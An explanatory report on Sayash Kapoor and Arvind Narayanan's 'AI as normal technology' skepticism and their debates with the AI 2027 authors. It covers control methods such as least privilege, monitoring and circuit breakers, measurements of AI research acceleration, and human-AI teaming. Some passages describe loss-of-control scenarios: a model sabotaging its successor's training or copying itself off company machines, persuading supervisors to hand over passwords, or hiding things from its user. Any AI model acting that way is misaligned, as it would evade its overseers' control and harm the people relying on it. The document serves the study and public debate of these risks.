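# Sayash Kapoor's skepticism of superintelligence, fast takeoff and loss of control

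## What does Kapoor claim about superintelligence and loss of control?

Sayash Kapoor is a computer scientist who studies what AI systems can do in real use and how much of that ability ends up affecting society. Kapoor did doctoral research at Princeton University and wrote *AI Snake Oil* with the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, a book and newsletter about the present-day effects of AI. Much of Kapoor's other work is on testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own using software tools.

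In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Writing in the newsletter, by then renamed *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and four colleagues pointed out that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines. Google had not released the prompt, code or logs, so outsiders could not check whether the agents had copied an existing system. Kapoor and his colleagues still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods with little or no human help.

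The newsletter takes its new name from the essay that made Kapoor and Narayanan widely known, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. In it, they argue against an idea that Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good foresaw an "intelligence explosion" that would leave humans far behind.

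The current vocabulary grew out of that argument:

- **Superintelligence** is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.
- **Recursive self-improvement** is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes it as a compounding feedback loop.
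- **A fast takeoff** is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or a few years, usually by way of that loop.
- **Loss of control** is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests.
- **Alignment** is the work of training AI systems to behave as people intend. A misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user.

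Together, these make up what Kapoor and Narayanan call the superintelligence view, which holds that AI of this kind may come soon and could escape human control. Noah Smith, in his introduction to Naam's (2026) guest essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, says that belief in a fast takeoff is widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue instead that AI is "normal technology", which they mean as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool, nothing like a separate species. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, that people and organisations will stay in charge, and that a growing share of human work will consist of supervising AI. Their prescription is that people keep treating AI as something they can and should control, which Kapoor and Narayanan believe requires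 neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Many people accept only part of this view, agreeing that today's chatbots are tools but doubting that their successors will be.

### From capability to power to loss of control

In the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan describe the fear of losing control as a causal chain in which AI systems become more capable, greater capability gives them more power, and enough power lets them escape human control. Capability here means skill at tasks, while power means the ability to modify one's environment. A system can be capable without being powerful. For example, a model might be better than any engineer at running an electricity grid but have no connection to a grid, no password and no authority to give orders.

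Kapoor and Narayanan don't dispute the first step in the argument for loss of control. They write that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and that for this argument it doesn't matter whether the result is humanlike or superhuman. They would rather drop the word "intelligence" altogether, and they call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive of it. Their skepticism is about what happens after AI becomes very capable.

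That leaves two ways to prevent harm, either by limiting the power a capable system can gain or by aligning it. People who hold the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can keep an arbitrarily capable system from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, so they work on alignment, in the hope that a system with vast power will at least not turn it against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that people can rely so heavily on alignment, and they think people can keep capable systems from becoming powerful in the first place.

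Kapoor and Narayanan would do this through control, in a broad sense of the word. They favor methods that fall between leaving safety to the model's own judgment and having a person approve every action. The approval method, they argue, either leads the person to approve actions without really checking them or loses out to a less careful competitor. Their methods include audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and circuit breakers that halt operations when some measure passes a set threshold. They also include "least privilege", the cybersecurity rule that every actor gets only the access its task requires. This is perhaps the clearest example of their approach, because it limits a system's power without reducing its capability. Engineers already use most of these methods on ordinary software and machinery, which is a large part of why Kapoor and Narayanan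 see no need for a breakthrough.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their argument is conditional. They say control is much more tractable if AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, and especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. An AI that could persuade its supervisors to hand over passwords would turn its capability directly into power, and least privilege would not help much. The argument also requires people to want to withhold power from AI. For this, Kapoor and Narayanan rely mostly on the market, since they expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth deploying, and they want regulation to strengthen that incentive.

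Their claims are limited in scope. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects. The world they describe contains AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they do not say that progress ends there. They say they do not know what comes afterwards. They note that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world, but futile to try to predict computers. They also leave military AI out of the analysis.

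They also give no probabilities, so a reader who worries about a one-in-twenty risk of catastrophe has no figure in the essay to dispute. They describe what they regard as the median outcome, which could be right even if there is a serious chance of something much worse.

### The AI Futures Project and the debates of 2025

Two weeks before the essay appeared, the AI Futures Project coincidentally published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The project is a nonprofit that tries to forecast the future of AI, and its founder and executive director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *AI 2027* describes how the world might get to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, by 2027, and to an AI takeover by 2030. In a happier branch, developers succeed at alignment and people live alongside systems far more capable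 than themselves. People soon began discussing the two texts together, and the scenario's authors became Kapoor and Narayanan's main critics.

Kapoor debated both Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, a forecaster and co-author of *AI 2027*. Americans for Responsible Innovation hosted the debate with Lifland on 6 May 2025. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of that debate, reports that Kapoor argued AI excels at some work but remains very limited at other work, and that many jobs would turn into monitoring and verifying what AI produces. Lifland granted that this forecast was plausible but thought human monitoring would be a brief transitional stage, because AI systems would soon do it better. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest using simpler, more reliable AI systems to oversee more capable ones, so both sides expect AI to monitor AI. They disagree about whether people will keep a meaningful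 role in overseeing those systems.

The organisation's written reply came in mid-2025. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team disputed six of the essay's theses:

- that advanced AI will spread slowly
- that progress has strict speed limits
- that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible
- that control is enough without alignment
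- that policymakers can set "speculative" risks apart and give them low priority
- that nobody need prepare for dangers that are not yet close

Recursive self-improvement underlies all six. The team expects it to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that any list of things AI cannot do becomes irrelevant. They also argue that the essay focuses on slow adoption in the wrong places, such as hospitals and courts, when the adopters who matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. They say a company with superintelligence could use it to remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If that is right, capability leads to power, and Kapoor and Narayanan cannot block that step as they hope to.

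### The restatement and the common ground

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in September with *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which now presented their thesis as a causal claim. They argued that a long causal chain separates a gain in capability from an effect on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so society can intervene at many points. They wrote that all of this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, and redesigning its internals cannot remove them.

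That explains why Kapoor and Narayanan had said so little about recursive self-improvement, which their critics consider the central question and they do not. Yet in a footnote to the guide, they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. The footnote weakens the main text but doesn't contradict it, because someone can expect outside limits to constrain self-improving AI and still be less sure of this than they are for the AI of 2025.

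Some readers warmed to the essay after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, but Kapoor and Narayanan told them they might have misunderstood it. The essay predicts slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak product launch nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against it. This is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test by watching what new models can do. The evidence has to come from how organisations use AI and whether their controls work.

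The guide also separates the economic argument from the safety argument, and notes that a reader may accept one without the other. In May 2026, replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that the distinction matters for deliberate misuse because slow adoption delays AI's effect on jobs, but an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to change its habits. For protection against attackers, they rely on resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning.

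In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and others spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements between the two camps about the near term, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which the two teams revised together and published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Its central concept is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply.

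The AI Futures Project agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This is the closest Kapoor has come to accepting a test of his view. However, he and Narayanan think that strong AGI cannot be built in a laboratory by scaling up existing models, because building it would take a long feedback loop with the real world. If it arrived gradually through that process, their framework might survive. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project's median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland).

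The joint statement shows more agreement on safety than the public dispute would suggest. Both teams call alignment unsolved and say that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. The AI Futures Project endorses this approach of keeping capable AI from gaining power for today's weaker systems. Its members disagree with Kapoor about later systems, because they expect every form of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

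### What changed by November 2026

In a July 2026 conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave recursive self-improvement as the example. This was a weaker claim than the earlier guide's, which was that the thesis would survive self-improvement. However, Narayanan was speaking alone, and he added that he was not very worried about the prospect.

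On 10 November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan launched a nonprofit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), with Rishi Bommasani, a senior research scholar at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out the lab's four theses. The first is that advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology. The second is that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of the transformation more than progress in capabilities will. The third is that existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. The fourth is that society needs a broad portfolio of defences against AI risks, that alignment is only one part of it, and that resilience, now the most neglected part, must become central.

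Kapoor and colleagues place STABL among people who take seriously both AI's potential and the bottlenecks that slow its effects. They contrast this group with technological determinists, who think superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, and with people who treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They count many AI chief executives as determinists, along with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who try to keep society safe mainly by slowing AI down. In medicine, for example, a determinist predicts that superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and a defender of the status quo replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but want to ask how to make drug testing faster.

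Most of this was already in the 2025 essay, including the comparison with general-purpose technologies, the slow pace of institutions and the preference for defences outside the model. The essay had also conceded that capabilities would keep improving, so the statement that they will "continue improving quickly" mainly adds that the improvement will be fast. The new criticism of people who defend the status quo is a change of emphasis. The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan said in September 2025 that they did not discuss it much, but it is now at the top of STABL's research agenda.

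Kapoor and colleagues do not share their critics' forecast, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously because their model of progress differs from the one behind most predictions of it. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks with easily checked answers, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones, so their evaluation project, CRUX, asks agents to do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The group plans to repeat the exercise regularly with better models.

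## Why does Kapoor doubt a fast takeoff?

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt a fast takeoff mainly because they think technology spreads slowly. They say this would hold even if AI research became arbitrarily fast, because people feel the effects of an invention only once they put it to use. They also think, less confidently, that AI research has its own speed limits. The two claims need separate treatment, because even if technology spreads slowly through the whole economy, that might give little protection against an accident inside an AI company.

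### From methods to adoption

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish between methods, applications, adoption and diffusion. Methods are general techniques, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Applications are the products companies build with them. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of a technology through society, which often requires changes to laws, social norms and the way firms are organised. Researchers sometimes improve a method suddenly, but the later stages take much longer.

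Their main historical example is electricity, which they take from the work of Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electric dynamos had almost no visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently and giving them more autonomy. Firms had to learn all this by experiment, and would have had to even with better dynamos.

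Kapoor and Narayanan see similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are costly. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Safety is a major reason for this caution. For example, the health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was drawing on doctors' own diagnoses.

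Building the applications can also be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data, which improved the software further. That loop took more than two decades because each round happened on real roads and companies could expand only as fast as safety allowed. Kapoor and Narayanan think most consequential work is more like driving than chess. They add that much of what organisations know is not written down, so the loop may have to run separately in each industry or even each firm.

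The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, the two decades reflect how much data AI needs to learn, and future systems may need far less. This is a good objection to treating any particular number of years as fixed. But a system that learned to drive quickly would still have to convince people that it drives safely. People have long experience with teenage drivers and know roughly what to expect from them, whereas a new kind of driver would need to build a track record.

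The team argues that the essay looks at the wrong adopters because the most aggressive users will set the pace. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Kapoor and Narayanan had anticipated part of this reply. They pointed out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, but the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters, because wide but light use does not reorganise an economy. A catastrophe, however, might need only one reckless user, so average use matters less for safety than for economic growth.

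### Does slow diffusion help inside a laboratory?

AI companies are probably the most aggressive adopters of AI. They face little regulation, they know how to use AI, and they can use a new model in their own research immediately. Unlike the factory owners in the electricity example, they make the technology themselves and have already reorganized their work around it. The AI Futures Project expects a fast takeoff to start inside these companies.

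Kapoor and Narayanan again answer that the risks come mainly from deployment. But a company might use a model well ahead of anything on the market to design the next one, letting it edit the company's code and run experiments on its computers. The company would then have deployed the model without releasing it. If the model sabotaged its successor's training or copied itself to outside machines, the slow adoption of new technology elsewhere, such as in hospitals that still use software from the 1990s, wouldn't prevent it.

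Slow diffusion therefore does not prevent this kind of danger. It might limit the consequences of an escape, because fewer power grids and banks would already be under AI control. To prevent the escape itself, the company would need restricted access and close monitoring, so Kapoor and Narayanan have to rely instead on their argument about control. They consider the possibility that an AI agent could escape and copy itself, but they treat it as a misalignment problem.

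Outsiders may also be slow to notice a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump. That reading no longer fits once unreleased models are included. Leaders from several AI companies have warned that AI research could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, in a statement that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced on his website.

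### Limits on AI methods

If slow diffusion can't rule out trouble inside a laboratory, it matters more whether research there can take off. Kapoor and Narayanan give several reasons to doubt that it can.

One reason is that AI researchers herd around popular ideas. The number of AI papers was doubling in less than two years when Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, but more papers do not necessarily mean more new ideas. Researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and most have now worked for nearly a decade on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, despite its well-known limitations. Kapoor and Narayanan cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Presumably, many more papers by AI agents could make this worse.

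Computing power is another limit. A shortage of suitable hardware held back neural networks in the past, and cost still restricts which new approaches researchers can try. Kapoor and Narayanan also stress that some knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and that societies should not let AI developers scale up these experiments quickly. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI will rapidly transform medicine, but a weaker reason to doubt recursive self-improvement, because most AI experiments need computers rather than human volunteers.

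The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research might become resistant to new ideas. Anthropic is less favourable to the herding argument. As The Decoder reported, the company agrees that breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, but says that most progress in between is incremental work that its Claude models now do well. If so, a field stuck on one idea can still develop it very fast. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce "research taste", meaning good judgment about which problems and experiments to pursue.

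Kapoor and Narayanan thought it more likely that automation would play a gradually increasing role in AI research than that self-improvement would begin at a single moment. They wrote that recursive self-improvement might be possible, and might even speed up methods without bound. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect a single moment either, but its members point out that an exponential curve is continuous, and that a continuous slope can be as steep as the face of Mount Everest. So gradual automation counts against a fast takeoff only if it is also slow.

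### Is AI research speeding up?

The most detailed evidence is in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

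The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.

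METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but this figure is much less certain than the speed-up itself. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't fully check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

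In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure deserves some caution because people still supervised that work and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Even so, most readers would have expected a gradual increase to be slower than this.

METR also tracks time horizons, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. The best models in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about threefold a year. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities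 are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the estimates of how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

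METR's findings at Anthropic persuaded Kapoor's main critics to bring their forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now think AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

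### The CRUX test

All these measurements rely heavily on tasks with clear answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined how agents do on tasks without them. For their CRUX project, they devised a method they call shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's original authors to review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same problem.

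They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving unfamiliar kinds of data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had web access, rented processors and $3,000 each to spend on the model. They had six days, including a one-day extension.

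The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute found the experimental choices bizarre and thought the agent had arrived at its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the other agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after a few had failed. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

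The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they lacked judgment. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring ideas and settled on one after five hours. The agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer for criticism, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. In response, the agents added caveats to their claims and carried on in the same direction. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

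Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or set of tools.

The results cannot show what later models will do, and Anthropic has already released several since Opus 4.8. The CRUX data also suggest how developers might fix the weakness. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same flaws as the human experts. If an AI reviewer can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments as a reward to train models to do better research. But both papers were bad, so this test cannot show whether the AI reviewers have good judgment or simply reject everything.

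### How much research has checkable answers?

Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI to do better on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones because of how reinforcement learning works. Developers let a model attempt a task many times and reward the attempts that succeed. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It is much harder for something like choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined and may take years to confirm. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to score. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that the bar exam, for example, tests legal knowledge far better than the ability to practise law.

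Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that the gap remains. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Kapoor welcomed this kind of test and was not surprised by the result. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, but rated their novelty low. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so the gap may not be permanent.

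Performance on benchmarks also differs from performance in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

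This is compatible with METR's finding of a twofold speed-up, because METR measured the pace of a company in which people still choose the directions, while the CRUX team took the people out. A company could get much faster without ever automating its researchers' judgment, but the work left to people would limit the speed-up. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, research would go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did everything else instantly. A tenfold speed-up would still be extraordinary. The limit depends on how large the human share is, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

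In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that considerations like these affect the speed and scale of AI's effects but not their direction. Someone could accept every bottleneck in this section and still expect AI to eventually take over more and more of the work, including the research. The delay would matter a great deal to Kapoor and Narayanan, who are counting on institutions having time to adapt, but it would not settle whether people can stay in control of the AI that is eventually developed.

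## Can people using AI keep up with the most capable AI?

One of Kapoor and Narayanan's main reasons for thinking people can stay in control is that people will have AI too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that AI working alone should be compared with people using AI, not with unaided people. They expect people using AI to keep up with AI working alone at almost everything.

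### From intelligence to power

Discussions of superintelligence often include a diagram that ranks species by intelligence, with future AI far above humans. Kapoor and Narayanan object that nobody has a good definition of intelligence that works across species, let alone one that would put them all on a single scale. They also think intelligence is the wrong thing to measure, because AI's effects on the world depend on power over one's environment.

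People today are biologically very similar to their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Kapoor and Narayanan say that modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, are in a sense already superintelligent compared with humans before technology. They see AI as another tool that makes the people who use it more powerful as it improves. They conclude that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

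Kapoor and Narayanan admit that chess is an exception, because a chess program is so much better than any person that a human partner can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They attribute this to speed, which they think rarely matters elsewhere because most work doesn't require split-second reactions or long chains of rapid calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole.

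The AI Futures Project replies with a joke from *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* (2017), a parody in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the standard objections to superintelligence to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human. By this reasoning, size is hard to define across species, since it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and a person standing on top of a train is larger than the train alone. People can still say that a jumbo jet is larger than a human. Similarly, Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

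This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, because a concept can be fuzzy in the middle and still clear at the extremes. It is a weaker answer to the point about power, since Kapoor and Narayanan could accept that AI will be to humans as Mozart is to the shrew and still ask what the AI will have access to. But the person on the train is a problem for their comparison between AI and people with AI, because that person is higher up than the train but isn't driving it.

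### What does the person add?

Suppose an AI system gets 90 out of 100 decisions right. A person who copies all its answers also gets 90, so in that sense people with AI can always keep up with AI. To do better, the person has to know which ten answers are wrong. If the person overrides the system 20 times and the system was right in 15 of those cases, the person's score falls to 80 at best.

People with AI match AI only if they know when to defer, and a person who always defers adds nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan use the comparison to argue that people can stay in control, but a person who approves everything the AI proposes has no control over it. The comparison therefore supports their argument only where people still contribute something or have real authority over what the AI does. Authority doesn't require greater skill, since a hospital manager can suspend a surgeon without being able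 to operate. But the manager needs some way to find out that the surgery is going badly, and people overseeing AI likewise depend heavily on audits, monitoring and the other methods of control.

The comparison also assumes that the AI acts in its user's interest. An AI system that hides things from its user doesn't add to that user's power. Kapoor and Narayanan could reply that people will check it with simpler systems they trust. But then people with simple AI would have to keep up with the best AI, which is much harder than keeping up by using the best AI themselves.

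Experiments on human–AI teams give some reason for concern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, the teams did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. Teams had more success at creating content than at making decisions.

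In medicine, people using AI can do much worse than the AI does alone. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was no better than people using any other source they chose. Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

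All these experiments used models that are now old, and many of the people had little practice with them. Better training could improve the teams. But better models also raise the score that a team has to beat, and chess shows that a team's advantage may not last. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Garry Kasparov describes a 2005 tournament in which people paired with computers beat the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two amateurs who were very good at managing their three machines. Twenty years later, Kapoor and Narayanan treated it as obvious that the human should defer to the computer.

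### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for some 150 years. The proof, which Alpöge had found with Claude, consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the people who work on Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

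The AI critic Gary Marcus thinks a great deal of this was Alpöge's doing. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have done it alone, because the proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. The proof also relied on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had spent years building.

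Alpöge's own account gives Claude more of the credit. In the statement quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes having the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, then finding the right counterpart to that setting in the real problem. After that, Alpöge says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Some of the mathematics was outside Alpöge's expertise.

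This supports Kapoor and Narayanan up to a point. As they would expect, Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the direction, and Claude did technical work that Alpöge could not have done. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans at arguably the hardest kind of thinking. AI could have overtaken unaided humans without overtaking Alpöge working with Claude. But nobody has shown that Claude needed Alpöge, and Marcus claims this only as far as he can tell. Other recent results needed much less human help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the *Quanta* journalist Konstantin Kakaes compared the proof with the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

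People also don't yet understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that no human has read all the code, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, but the guide still rests on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

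Mathematicians can nevertheless trust the result, because Lean is a fairly simple program that checks work no person could check by hand. This is encouraging for Kapoor and Narayanan, since it means people don't always have to match an AI system, or even follow its reasoning, to catch its mistakes. But Marcus points out that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. A company whose AI wrote a 250,000-page business plan would have no program like Lean to check it.

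### Forecasting and irreducible error

Kapoor and Narayanan make two predictions that, if wrong, would be some evidence against their view of human ability. They predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They add that the forecasting prediction applies particularly to teams of people, and especially to teams with simple automated tools.

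Both claims are bolder than the argument about people using AI requires. They compare AI with humans who have only simple tools. AI could beat those humans at forecasting, and people using that same AI might still keep up with it.

The reasoning behind the predictions is that these tasks have a high irreducible error, the part of an outcome that nobody can predict, and that trained people are already close to the limit. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, a president has a 70% chance of re-election. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is:

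*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster predicts 70% and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A slightly worse forecaster predicts 60% and has an expected score of 0.22. Nearly all of this error comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which no amount of skill can remove, so even a perfect AI would barely beat a good human.

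But the first term depends on what the forecaster knows. If some obscure local data separated the 70% elections into two groups, with two thirds really at 95% and the rest at 20%, someone who had that data would expect to score about 0.085. So whether people are near the limit depends partly on how much useful information they are missing.

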